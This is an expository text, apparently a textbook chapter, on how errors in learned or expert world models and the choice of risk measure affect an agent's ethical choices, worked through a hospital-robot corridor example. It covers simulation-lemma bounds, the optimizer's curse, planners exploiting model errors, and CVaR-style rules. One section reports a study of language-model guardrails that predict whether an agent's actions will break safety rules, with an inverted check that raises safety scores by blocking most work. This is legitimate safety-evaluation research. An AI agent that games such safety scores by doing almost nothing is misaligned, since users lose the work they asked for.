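Suppose that after each of the three actions the robot takes the same lift to the ward. The engineers estimate a 0.02 probability that someone is harmed in the lift, which would have a cost of 100, but the true probability is 0.05. The estimated costs of PASS and DETOUR are 3.0 and 3.5, and the true costs are 6.0 and 6.5. The two errors add up to 6, twelve times the margin between the actions, but the cost of PASS is still lower by 0.5.

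Other errors cancel only in part. Suppose the robot could also pass slowly, which reduces the probability of injury from 0.01 to 0.004 but adds a delay cost of 0.8. The slow pass then has an expected cost of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary pass. If the simulator makes patients too steady on their feet, and both true probabilities are 1.3 times as high as estimated, the ordinary pass costs 1.3 and the slow one 1.32. The errors of 0.3 and 0.12 add up to more than twice the original margin of 0.2, but the ordinary pass is still better because both errors have the same sign and partly cancel when the costs are compared. If the true probabilities are 1.4 times as high, the costs are 1.4 and 1.36, and the slow pass is better.

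Engineers can use this by simulating every action in the same situations, with the same patient and the same floor, and averaging the differences in cost. Many of the simulator's errors then affect both actions and cancel out. But in the original corridor example no errors cancel, because only PASS carries a risk of injury.

### How errors build up over many steps

A small error in the probability at each step can reverse a ranking over many steps even if it wouldn't over one. In the Lost Insulin problem, stealing costs 5 and each death costs 10. Suppose Hal thinks his hourly risk of death while he waits is 0.05, when it is really 0.08. If the delivery is one hour away, he estimates the cost of waiting at 0.5 and the true cost is 0.8. Both are far below 5, so the error doesn't change the ranking. If the delivery is ten hours away, he estimates the cost of waiting at 10 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 4.0,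 but the true cost is 10 × (1 − 0.92¹⁰) = 5.7. He should steal, but waiting ranks higher on his estimate. The hourly risk at which waiting and stealing have equal expected cost is 0.5 for a one-hour wait and 0.067 for a ten-hour wait.

The *simulation lemma* limits how much such errors can add up to when an agent follows the same policy in the real world and in its model. In the usual form, the cost of each step is between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ applies to later steps, so the total can be at most 1/(1 − γ). Let ε_T be the largest L1 distance, in any state, between the true and modelled probabilities of the next state. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected cost of a single step. Then for every policy π and starting state s:

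|J^π(s) − Ĵ^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

An error in the cost of a step counts once for each step, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). An error in the transition probabilities is more serious because it can put the agent in the wrong state, which may change everything that follows. At each step the model misplaces up to ε_T/2 of the probability, and each misplaced part can change the remaining total by up to 1/(1 − γ), so this factor appears squared. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this build-up of errors as the reason some researchers simulate only short runs of fewer than ten steps in a learned model.

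Kearns and Singh proved the original lemma in 2002 under a different condition, that every transition probability is accurate to within a small tolerance. They also worked out how many times an agent must try each action in a state to reach that accuracy. The number of trials grows with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the acceptable error in the total multiplies the trials by 16. The result shows that learning is possible in a reasonable time, but it is not a practical estimate of how much data a hospital would need.

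The usual form assumes that the cost of a step depends only on the state and the action. Ethical costs often also depend on the successor state, for example on whether someone has been injured. An error in the transition probabilities then also changes the expected cost of the step, by up to ε_T/2 when costs range from 0 to 1, and ε_R should include this change.

### The tight version

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual bound is often far too high. The bound adds another ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at every step. With an L1 error of 0.1, that is 5% per step, which comes to 100% after 20 steps and an impossible 200% after 40. Adding up a robot's daily risks of causing a harm that can happen only once can also give a total above 100%.

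The proof tracks how much probability the true and modelled distributions share. This *overlap* is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the true and modelled probabilities, and it equals 1 minus half the L1 distance. The real world and the model start in the same state, so the overlap is 1 at first. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it survives each step, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains after t steps. This lower bound shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. With ε_T = 0.1, it is 95% after one step, about 60% after ten and about 36% after 20.

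Within the overlap, the real and modelled costs of a step differ by at most ε_R. Outside it, they differ by at most 1. Adding up these differences over all steps, with discounting, gives:

|J^π(s) − Ĵ^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table compares the two bounds when the one-step costs are exactly right, so that ε_R = 0:

| Discount factor γ | L1 error ε_T | Usual bound | Tight bound | Largest possible total |
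|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 19 | 9.7 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 495 | 83 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 | 100 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the usual bound allows an error of 495 in a total that cannot exceed 100, so it gives no information. The tight bound is always within the possible range. The two bounds nearly agree for very small errors in the probabilities, because the usual bound is the best straight-line approximation to the tight one near zero.

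Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no better bound is possible from the same information. In terms of costs, an example is a patient whose pain has a cost of 1 at every step and never ends, while the model gives a 5% chance of permanent relief at each step. With γ = 0.95, the true total is 20 and the model's total is 10.3, so the difference is 9.7, the most the bound allows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the result to argue that further progress has to come from how researchers train their models, not from a tighter analysis.

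Lobel and Parr also give a version for a fixed number of steps H without discounting, which suits ethical costs better when there is no good reason to discount later harm. With exact one-step costs, the usual bound is ε_T × H(H − 1)/4 and the tight one is:

H − (2/ε_T) × (1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H)

For an L1 error of 0.1, the bounds are 2.25 and about 2.0 over ten steps, and 247.5 and about 80 over 100 steps.

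Tasks that end only when the agent reaches a goal are harder to cover. Suppose a robot is stuck at the bottom of a staircase, and its model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance each minute that somebody will rescue it, so the model's expected wait is 1,000 minutes. If the true chance is zero, the wait is endless, although the L1 error is only 0.002. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) contains a simulation lemma for such tasks, but the lemma needs an extra condition linking the model's accuracy to the policy's cost in the model. The lemma also requires every step to have a cost above zero, and its guarantee weakens as the smallest cost approaches zero.

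### The loss from acting on the wrong model

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two worlds. An agent choosing a policy needs to know how much worse its choice could be than the truly best one. Let π̂ be the policy with the lowest cost in the model and π* the policy with the lowest true cost. The loss splits into three parts:

J(π̂) − J(π*) = [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − J(π*)]

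The middle part cannot be positive, because π̂ has the lowest expected cost in the model. The other two parts are the model's errors about the two policies. If the model's error is at most B for every policy, the loss is at most 2B. The factor is two because the model can underestimate a bad policy's cost and overestimate a good one's, as in the margin condition.

Doubling the bound makes the guarantees much weaker. With γ = 0.95 and an L1 error of 0.1, the doubled tight bound allows a loss of 19.5 out of a possible 20. With γ = 0.99, it allows 166, which is more than the largest possible total. At γ = 0.95, the bound guarantees the order of two policies whose expected costs differ by 1 only if the L1 error is below about 0.0027 in every state.

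Lobel and Parr prove that the bound on the error for a single policy is tight, but their proof does not cover the doubled bound. Kolomeytsev shows that a factor of nearly two can occur, by constructing a three-step problem with two actions in which the model's scores are wrong by η and the loss can be made arbitrarily close to 2γη.

A wrong ranking often raises the expected cost by much less than this. If the true probability of injury is 0.016, a robot that still chooses PASS chooses wrongly, but its expected cost is only 0.1 higher than with DETOUR. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) describes the general pattern. The agent rarely confuses two actions when the gap between them is much larger than the noise in the estimates, and confusing them hardly matters when the gap is much smaller. The loss is greatest when the gap and the noise are both substantial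 and about the same size.

Farahmand uses a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states to show that an agent's choices can improve faster than its cost estimates. The agent updated its estimates by value iteration with a discount factor of 0.95. After k rounds, the largest error in the estimates had shrunk in proportion to 0.95^k, but the loss from acting on them had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its starting value and the loss to about 1%. Few states in this problem had two actions that were almost equally good, so the agent usually ranked the actions correctly long before its estimates were accurate.

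An ethical agent should not rely too much on this result, because it depends on close calls being rare. A designer would have to check that for the problem at hand. *Taming the Noise* also warns that errors can spread from one state to another during learning. An action with a large disadvantage can then appear best because it leads to states whose costs the agent has badly underestimated.

### Worst cases and actual rankings

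The bounds describe the worst case for errors of a given size. Lecture notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (2025) give an exact formula for the error in a policy's expected cost over a fixed number of steps when only the transition probabilities are wrong. For each step, the formula takes the model's estimate of the expected cost of everything that follows and calculates how much it changes when the true probabilities for that step replace the modelled ones. It averages this change over the states the policy actually reaches, then adds up the averages for all the steps.

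The formula explains why the actual error is often far below the bound. A mistake adds nothing if it concerns a state that the policy never reaches, or which of two equally costly states comes next. An overestimate at one step can also offset an underestimate at another. If a hospital robot never enters one wing, its model could be completely wrong about that wing without affecting the ranking of its routes elsewhere. The simulation lemma would still give a useless bound, because ε_T is the largest error across all states, including those in that wing.

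Luo and colleagues criticize the lemma for this reason and add that the largest error is hard to measure in practice. They describe an alternative bound that uses the average error over the situations in the training data, plus a second term that grows as the policy being evaluated differs more from the one that collected the data. A model trained on data from a robot that almost always takes detours may therefore have a low average error and still predict poorly what happens when the robot passes a patient.

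A model with very few mistakes can also rank actions badly. In one of Jiang's examples, an agent moves around a grid where a row of obstacles has a single gate, and the only reward is on the other side. The model is correct everywhere except at the gate, where it has another obstacle. In the model, no policy can reach the reward, so all policies are equally good. The agent may have to try the obstacles one by one to find the gate, as it would with no model.

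## Learned models and underestimated harm

In the corridor example, the engineers supply the probability of an injury. A robot can also learn its transition model from a record of what has happened, in which each entry lists a state, an action and the successor state that followed. With a short list of states, learning is a matter of counting:

P̂(s′|s,a) = (times that a led from s to s′) / (times that the agent took a in s)

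Three injuries in 300 recorded passes give an estimated injury risk of 0.01. If the robot has never passed a patient, the formula divides zero by zero and the designer has to choose a default. Luo and colleagues describe two defaults. The first spreads the probability evenly over all states. With only two possible outcomes, that puts the risk of injury at 50% and the expected cost of PASS at 50. The second, from an algorithm called R-MAX, assumes the best possible result until the agent has tried the action often enough. PASS would then have an expected cost of 0, and the robot would start passing patients to collect data on the outcomes.

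Counting fails when there are too many states to visit, as with camera images. A neural network can still make predictions for unvisited states by generalizing from similar situations. Training reduces the average difference between the network's predictions and the recorded successor states. Some networks output a single successor state, and others a probability distribution. An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are sparse, so the amount of difference is a rough measure of model uncertainty. Given a situation and a proposed action, a language model can make the same kind of prediction in words.

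When experts specify a model, its assumptions are visible, so anyone can dispute an estimate such as 0.01. Experts can also include a danger that nobody has recorded yet. A learned model can capture patterns that no expert would think of, but its assumptions are spread across millions of parameters that nobody can interpret directly. Many systems combine the two approaches. Geisslinger's driving planner, for example, uses a physics formula to calculate the force of a crash and a neural network to predict how other people will move.

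### Common transitions and rare harms

Standard training rewards accuracy averaged over the recorded data, but expected harm often depends on events that are very rare in that data. A model that predicts "no injury" after every pass is right 99% of the time, but it gives PASS an expected cost of 0.

Models that output probabilities avoid this extreme, but the imbalance remains. Training usually minimizes a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

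KL = Σ P(s′|s,a) × ln[P(s′|s,a) / P̂(s′|s,a)]

The penalty for a model that estimates the risk of injury at 0.005 instead of 0.01 is 0.0019, almost the same as the 0.0018 penalty for estimating the chance of the short detour at 0.53 instead of 0.5. But the injury error lowers the expected cost of PASS by 0.5, which is as large as the margin between PASS and DETOUR, while the detour error changes an expected cost by only 0.03.

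A longer record does not help if it covers the same actions, as with the robot that always takes the detour. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe that prays every morning, believing that the sun will not rise otherwise. Nobody skips a day, so every sunrise fits the belief. By contrast, a robot that underestimates the danger of passing will get contrary evidence from the injuries it causes.

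Records also leave out failures. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the results of machine-learning programs. Its developers kept failed runs in the training data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where predictions matter most. A hospital robot trained only on uneventful trips would likewise be least accurate at predicting what happens when a trip goes wrong.

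### Weighting errors by their effect on cost

*Value-aware* training penalizes an error according to how much it changes the expected cost:

Loss = [Σ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) × J(s′)]²

Here J(s′) is the cost of arriving in s′ plus the expected cost of everything that follows. The recorded transitions are used in place of P, which is unknown. The error about injuries now has a loss of 0.5² = 0.25, and the error about detours has a loss of 0.03² = 0.0009, about 280 times smaller.

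This method needs J before the model exists, but J depends on the model and the policy, so designers have to alternate between estimating J and estimating the model. A model trained for one set of costs may also be poor for another, so a hospital that changed its severity scale might need to retrain the model. Errors can cancel inside the sum, so a model that overstates bruises and understates deaths could have a loss of zero. Weighting also doesn't help if the record contains no injuries, and if it contains only one, that event dominates the training.

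The experimental evidence for training aimed at decisions is mixed. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 72 training runs, covering six objectives, four simulated tasks and three random starts. Models trained with some objectives predicted the differences between actions more accurately, but the researchers could not confirm that agents succeeded more often than with ordinary training of the same length. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) trained language models so that an agent would make the same decision after reading a predicted state as after reading the real one. Agreement over long sequences improved substantially in the main setting but unevenly in others.

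### Predictions built on predictions

To look several steps ahead, a model takes its own prediction as the starting point for the next one. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a limit on how far the errors can build up when a model predicts a single next state. Suppose each prediction is wrong by at most ε, and the real world multiplies the gap between two nearby states by at most L at each step. After k steps, the error is at most:

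ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

With ε = 1 cm and L = 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 cm. After 30 steps, it can reach 30 cm with L = 1 and almost 12 metres with L = 1.2. L is below 1 for a robot whose steering corrects small drifts, and above 1 for a patient who is losing their balance, because a slight difference in contact can decide whether they fall.

Actual errors are usually much smaller than such limits. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) tested a related bound on total reward in 525 simulated set-ups. The bound always held, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual error. Predicting several steps at once avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but Luo and colleagues point out that this is harder to learn, so each prediction may be less accurate.

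Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested long predictions in *From Word to World*. They trained a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to simulate four text environments, using 40,000 recorded episodes for each of three and 70,000 for the fourth. Seven other language models then acted as agents inside the learned model, and the researchers replayed the agents' actions in the real environments.

| Environment | Accuracy on the next state | Success when acting in the real environment | Success when replaying actions chosen in the model |
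|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

Plans transferred well in the three environments with fixed rules. TextWorld's low accuracy is partly an artefact, because correct predictions were marked wrong if they were worded differently. In the open-ended shop, agents lost a third of their successes. Some large failures also disappear in the averages. For example, GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the model but only 69% when its plans were replayed in the real environment. All the recorded episodes came from GPT-4o, whose plans transferred almost perfectly, so GPT-4o-mini may have taken actions that rarely appeared in those episodes.

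Longer predictions can also be more optimistic. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the reward planners predicted for their chosen plans with the reward they received. The planners overestimated the reward by 2.1 to 2.2 points when predicting 10 steps ahead and by 2.4 to 2.6 points at 30 steps. The paper attributes about 2 points of the overestimate to how it values later rewards, so the longer horizon can explain only the increase of about 0.4.

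### Lower prediction error without better choices

In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. Their models use camera images to predict where a plan will lead, and a planner picks the plan whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal. At each starting point, they fixed 128 candidate plans and ran every one in a simulator, so they knew how good each plan really was.

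They then gave the models extra training, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. In the development tests, prediction error fell in all 18, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7. In two of the combinations, the error fell by 23%. On a block-pushing task, this closed half of the gap between the plans the model selected and those it would have selected if it had known the true outcomes, but on a cube-moving task it closed none.

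Much of a model's error is the same for every candidate, like the engineers' error about the lift in the previous section, so removing it does not change the candidates' ranking. To isolate the error that can change the ranking, Lu and colleagues shifted and rescaled each model's predicted costs to fit the true costs as closely as possible, then measured the remaining error. Reductions in this error correlated with better choices on separate test data at 0.82, compared with 0.61 for reductions in ordinary prediction error. Because there were only 18 combinations, the difference between the correlations is suggestive, not firm.

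Min and colleagues found the same pattern with other models. The shared error was the larger part of the prediction error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the predicted differences between plans improved the ranking more than correcting the shared error, even though it left more total prediction error.

Designers should therefore test a model by how often it ranks actions in the wrong order. But this requires knowing what every action would have led to. A simulator can run 128 plans from the same starting point, but a hospital cannot try them all on one patient.

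### The optimizer's curse

Errors in estimated costs also make the chosen action look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens when an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, even if each estimate is correct on average.

Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the action with the lowest estimate. That estimate is too low unless all ten are too high, which has a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The average size of the underestimate is the expected value of the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution:

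∫ x × 10 × φ(x) × Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The chosen action therefore has an average estimated cost of 3.46, although its true cost is 5. The gap grows from 0.85 standard deviations with three actions to 2.04 with 30 and 3.24 with 1,000.

The gap shrinks as the differences between the options' true values grow. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average gap is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the average gap is 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time.

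When all the actions have the same expected cost, the curse doesn't lead to a worse choice. It can when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the robot can wait at a known cost of 1.8 or take one of ten untested routes past the patient, each with a true expected cost of 2.5. With the same errors as before, the lowest of the ten route estimates averages 0.96. About 94% of the time, at least one route has an estimate below 1.8, so the robot takes a route and raises the expected cost by 0.7. Every estimate was unbiased, but choosing the lowest one favours the actions the robot knows least about.

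Limiting expected harm does not solve this problem, because the robot can only check its estimate of the harm against the limit. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise concludes that meeting a cost limit inside a model does not prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly.

### Planners that find a model's errors

A planner that looks many steps ahead may compare thousands of plans. The one in *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 9,000 for each decision. If prediction errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the expected underestimate for the best-looking of N plans with the same true cost is at most σ√(2 ln N), or about 4.3σ for 9,000 plans. Similar plans have similar errors, which makes the effect smaller. But the planner samples in rounds, and each round generates new plans that resemble those with the lowest predicted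 cost so far. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut is safe, more and more of the plans will use it.

Researchers call this *model exploitation*. For example, if a robot's training data contain no case of it coming within half a metre of a patient, its model may predict that squeezing past at 10 cm is fast and harmless. A planner that minimizes predicted cost will then choose to squeeze past.

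*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that if the agent can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, a model is unexploitable only if it ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equal. The proof excludes cases where all policies have the same real value. It does not show that the planner will choose the worse policy of a reversed pair or that the loss will be large. The paper also uses Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma to derive a planning horizon within which a milder guarantee against such reversals holds.

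The damage from exploitation varies by task. Jia and colleagues distinguished failures in which the planner never tried a good plan from those in which the model ranked a bad plan above a good one. In 17 of one model's 20 failures on a block-pushing task, the model gave a known solution a lower cost than any of the 900 recorded candidates, so a better search could have helped.

On a set of robot-arm tasks, most failures came from how the model ranked actions. The cost measure was scored on how well it separated successes from failures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.94 when applied to real outcomes but 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions. Averaging the actions from the 30 most similar stretches of recorded demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

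*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) shows the effect in one scene. With four rounds of planning, the chosen plan had a predicted cost of 19.7 and the robot succeeded. With eight or twelve rounds, the predicted cost fell to 10.3 and the robot failed. This is only an illustration, because extra planning changed the result in only one of the eight scenes.

### Shrinking estimates and penalizing disagreement

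Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about what such actions usually cost. If true costs are normally distributed around m with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of σ, then:

Adjusted cost = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose we estimate from experience that routes past a patient have an average ethical cost of 2.5, with τ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Then w is 0.2, and an estimate of 0.96 becomes 2.19. That is above 1.8, so the robot waits.

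The adjustment depends on having a sensible prior, and it raises low estimates and lowers high ones. An estimate of 8 becomes 3.6, which makes a dangerous route look closer to average, so a bell-shaped prior suits delays better than rare disasters. Shrinking corrects the comparison between a route and waiting, but if all the routes have the same prior and equally reliable estimates, it leaves their order unchanged and does not help the robot choose between them.

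The other common remedy uses an ensemble and penalizes actions on which the models disagree:

Score = average predicted cost + β × standard deviation of the predicted costs

Suppose three models estimate the risk of injury from PASS at 0.003, 0.010 and 0.017. The average cost is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.57. With β = 1, PASS scores 1.57, so the robot chooses DETOUR, which scores 1.5. With β = 0.5, PASS scores 1.29 and the robot chooses it instead. β sets a compromise between averaging the models, as a Bayesian would, and preparing for the worst of them. A high β also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar actions that are in fact better.

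Lu and colleagues tested this on the block-pushing task. A single model succeeded in 89.6% of trials. Averaging three separately trained copies raised this to 90.8%, and adding the penalty with β = 1 raised it to 92.0%. A single model given three times as many candidate plans succeeded in 89.3%, so the gain came from combining models and not from the extra computation. But in the tests with fixed candidates, the penalty made the results worse. Averaging beat a single model in 16 of 18 combinations without the penalty and in 12 with it.

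An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. In the same experiments, copies trained by the same method shared most of their errors, with between 0 and 28% independent. If no frail patient appears in the training data, the three models may all predict that passing is harmless, and the penalty will be zero.

### Language models as predictors of harm

An AI agent that can publish files or control a stove could ask a language model whether its next action will cause harm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks.

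They first gave seven language models recorded situations and asked whether the current action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Overall accuracy was often high even when the models missed many violations. This can happen whenever violations are rare, as with the model that predicts "no injury" after every pass. Several models also missed more violations when predicting further ahead, though the increase was not steady.

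Zhao and colleagues then had four agents do the tasks with and without a compulsory check. A language model predicted the consequences of each checked action, and the system sent risky actions back for revision. Each arrow in the table goes from the number without the check to the number with it.

| Agent | Digital tasks: safety score | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
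|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four agents safer in the digital tasks but helped only one in the household tasks. It also increased text processing to about six times as much in the digital tasks and three times as much in the household ones. Predictions helped less when agents could choose whether to ask for them, and two of the four agents became less safe in the digital tasks when given that choice.

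A high safety score does not prove that the predictions were good. Reversing every prediction for the Qwen agent raised its safety score to 90.1 but lowered its completion score to 13.7. The reversed check blocked actions that the model had predicted to be safe, so the agent did very little and had few chances to break rules.

More accurate predictions of the next step did not help either. When the researchers instead ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result, the Qwen agent's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the language model's predictions. Such a trial shows an action's immediate effect, but not whether a later action will build on it to cause harm.

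## Rules that give bad outcomes extra weight

Better data and models make an expected cost more accurate, but many people would object to PASS even if its expected cost of 1.0 were exactly right. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They also point out that a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would stay in the garage.

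A *risk measure* is a formula that combines an action's possible costs and their probabilities into one number. Expected cost and worst possible cost are risk measures, and many others fall between them. Any of the three actions in the corridor can rank first, depending on the risk measure, even if the transition model is exactly right.

### Seven rules in the corridor

Write C for the uncertain cost of an action and E[C] for its expected cost. The simplest adjustment adds a multiple k of the standard deviation, so that an action scores worse if its cost varies more:

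Score = E[C] + k × SD(C)

PASS has a standard deviation of 9.95, so with k = 1 it scores 10.95. The economist Maurice Allais proposed a rule of this kind in 1953. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Allais also included skewness, which measures how lopsided the outcomes are.

The *entropic* measure uses an exponential function to give large costs more than proportional weight:

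Score = (1/θ) × ln E[e^(θC)]

The logarithm converts the result back to the original scale, so a cost of 1.8 that is certain to occur still scores 1.8. The score is close to the expected cost when θ is near 0 and approaches the worst possible cost as θ grows. For PASS with θ = 0.02, the average of e^(θC) is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × e² = 1.0639, and the score is ln(1.0639)/0.02 = 3.10.

*Value at risk* (VaR) is a cost that the action will probably not exceed. For a tail fraction α, it is the smallest number z for which P(C > z) ≤ α. For PASS, the 95% value at risk (α = 0.05) is 0, because the cost is above 0 only 1% of the time.

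*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost within the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 5% of passes are the 1% that injure the patient and another 4% that have zero cost, so the average is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0)/0.05 = 20. The *worst-case* rule uses only the highest possible cost, which is 100.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of severe harm. The agent discards every action that exceeds the limit and chooses the remaining action with the lowest expected cost. A limit of 0.5% on the probability of injury excludes PASS.

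The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With the costs ordered from the worst, c₁, to the best, cₙ, the rule is:

Score = c₁ − Σ r(P(C ≤ cᵢ)) × (cᵢ₋₁ − cᵢ), summed from i = 2 to n

If r(p) = p, the score is the expected cost. With r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less. PASS scores 100 − 0.99² × 100 = 1.99, and DETOUR scores 2 − 0.5² × 1 = 1.75.

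Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) illustrates the rule with a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility is only 3.10, so a person with that attitude to risk takes the stable job.

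The table applies all seven rules to the corridor. The last column keeps the costs fixed and changes only the probability of an injury.

| Rule | PASS | DETOUR | WAIT | Ranking | Injury probability above which PASS loses first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, for comparison | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | PASS, DETOUR, WAIT | 1.5% |
| Mean plus standard deviation, k = 1 | 10.95 | 2.0 | 1.8 | WAIT, DETOUR, PASS | 0.03% |
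| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.8 | DETOUR, PASS, WAIT | 0.88% |
| Entropic, θ = 0.02 | 3.10 | 1.50 | 1.8 | DETOUR, WAIT, PASS | 0.48% |
| 95% value at risk | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | PASS, WAIT, DETOUR | 5% |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 20 | 2 | 1.8 | WAIT, DETOUR, PASS | 0.09% |
| Worst case | 100 | 2 | 1.8 | WAIT, DETOUR, PASS | 0% |
| Injury limit of 0.5% | excluded | 1.5 | 1.8 | DETOUR, WAIT | 0.5% |
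| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 1.99 | 1.75 | 1.8 | DETOUR, WAIT, PASS | 0.88% |

CVaR at 5% exactly reverses the ranking by expected cost, and so does CVaR with any other tail smaller than half of all outcomes. The other rules are more sensitive to their settings. With the standard deviation, PASS ranks first if k is below about 0.05, DETOUR if k is between about 0.05 and 0.6, and WAIT if k is higher. With the entropic measure, PASS ranks first if θ is below about 0.008, and DETOUR ranks first from there until θ is about 3.3, where PASS scores almost 99.

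Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² is much milder than CVaR of the worst 5%. It raises the weight on the injury from 0.01 to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and it never more than doubles the ordinary weight of a harm. CVaR can multiply that weight by 20.

### What the rules leave out

The 95% value at risk ignores the injury, and would still be 0 if the injury were a death or a thousand deaths. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with two sets of costs. In the first, the possible costs are 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In the second, the probabilities are the same but the costs are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. With α = 0.3, the value at risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so an agent minimizing it would accept a 20% chance of catastrophe to lower the value at risk by 0.01.

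Chance constraints have the same weakness, because they limit how often the cost passes a threshold but not how far above it the cost goes. They suit yes-or-no events, such as whether a robot hits a wall. For harms of different sizes, a designer would need a separate limit for each grade of harm.

Statisticians sometimes see value at risk's insensitivity to rare, extreme costs as a strength. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that adding a tiny probability of an extreme cost can change a large class of risk measures, including CVaR, by any amount. If PASS also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster with a cost of one million, its expected cost would rise by about 10 and its CVaR by about 200, but its 95% value at risk would not change. Ignoring an extreme value is sensible when it is a recording error, but if the transition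 model is correct, the disaster is a real possibility and an ethical agent should not ignore it.

CVaR, by contrast, ignores everything outside the tail. A detour that always cost 2 would have the same CVaR as DETOUR, which has a 50% chance of costing only 1. Buchak avoids this by requiring r to rise with every increase in probability, so that every possible improvement has some weight. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the rule therefore satisfies *stochastic dominance*: if one action is at least as likely as another to reach every level of utility, and more likely to reach some, the rule ranks it higher. Easwaran also extends the rule to give the worst outcome infinite weight. This version gives the worst outcome priority, but unlike the ordinary worst-case rule, it satisfies stochastic dominance.

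### The axioms of coherence

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms for measuring financial risk, and called a measure that satisfies them *coherent*. Majumdar and Pavone adapt the axioms to robots by imagining a certification agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might do. Here ρ(C) denotes the risk measure.

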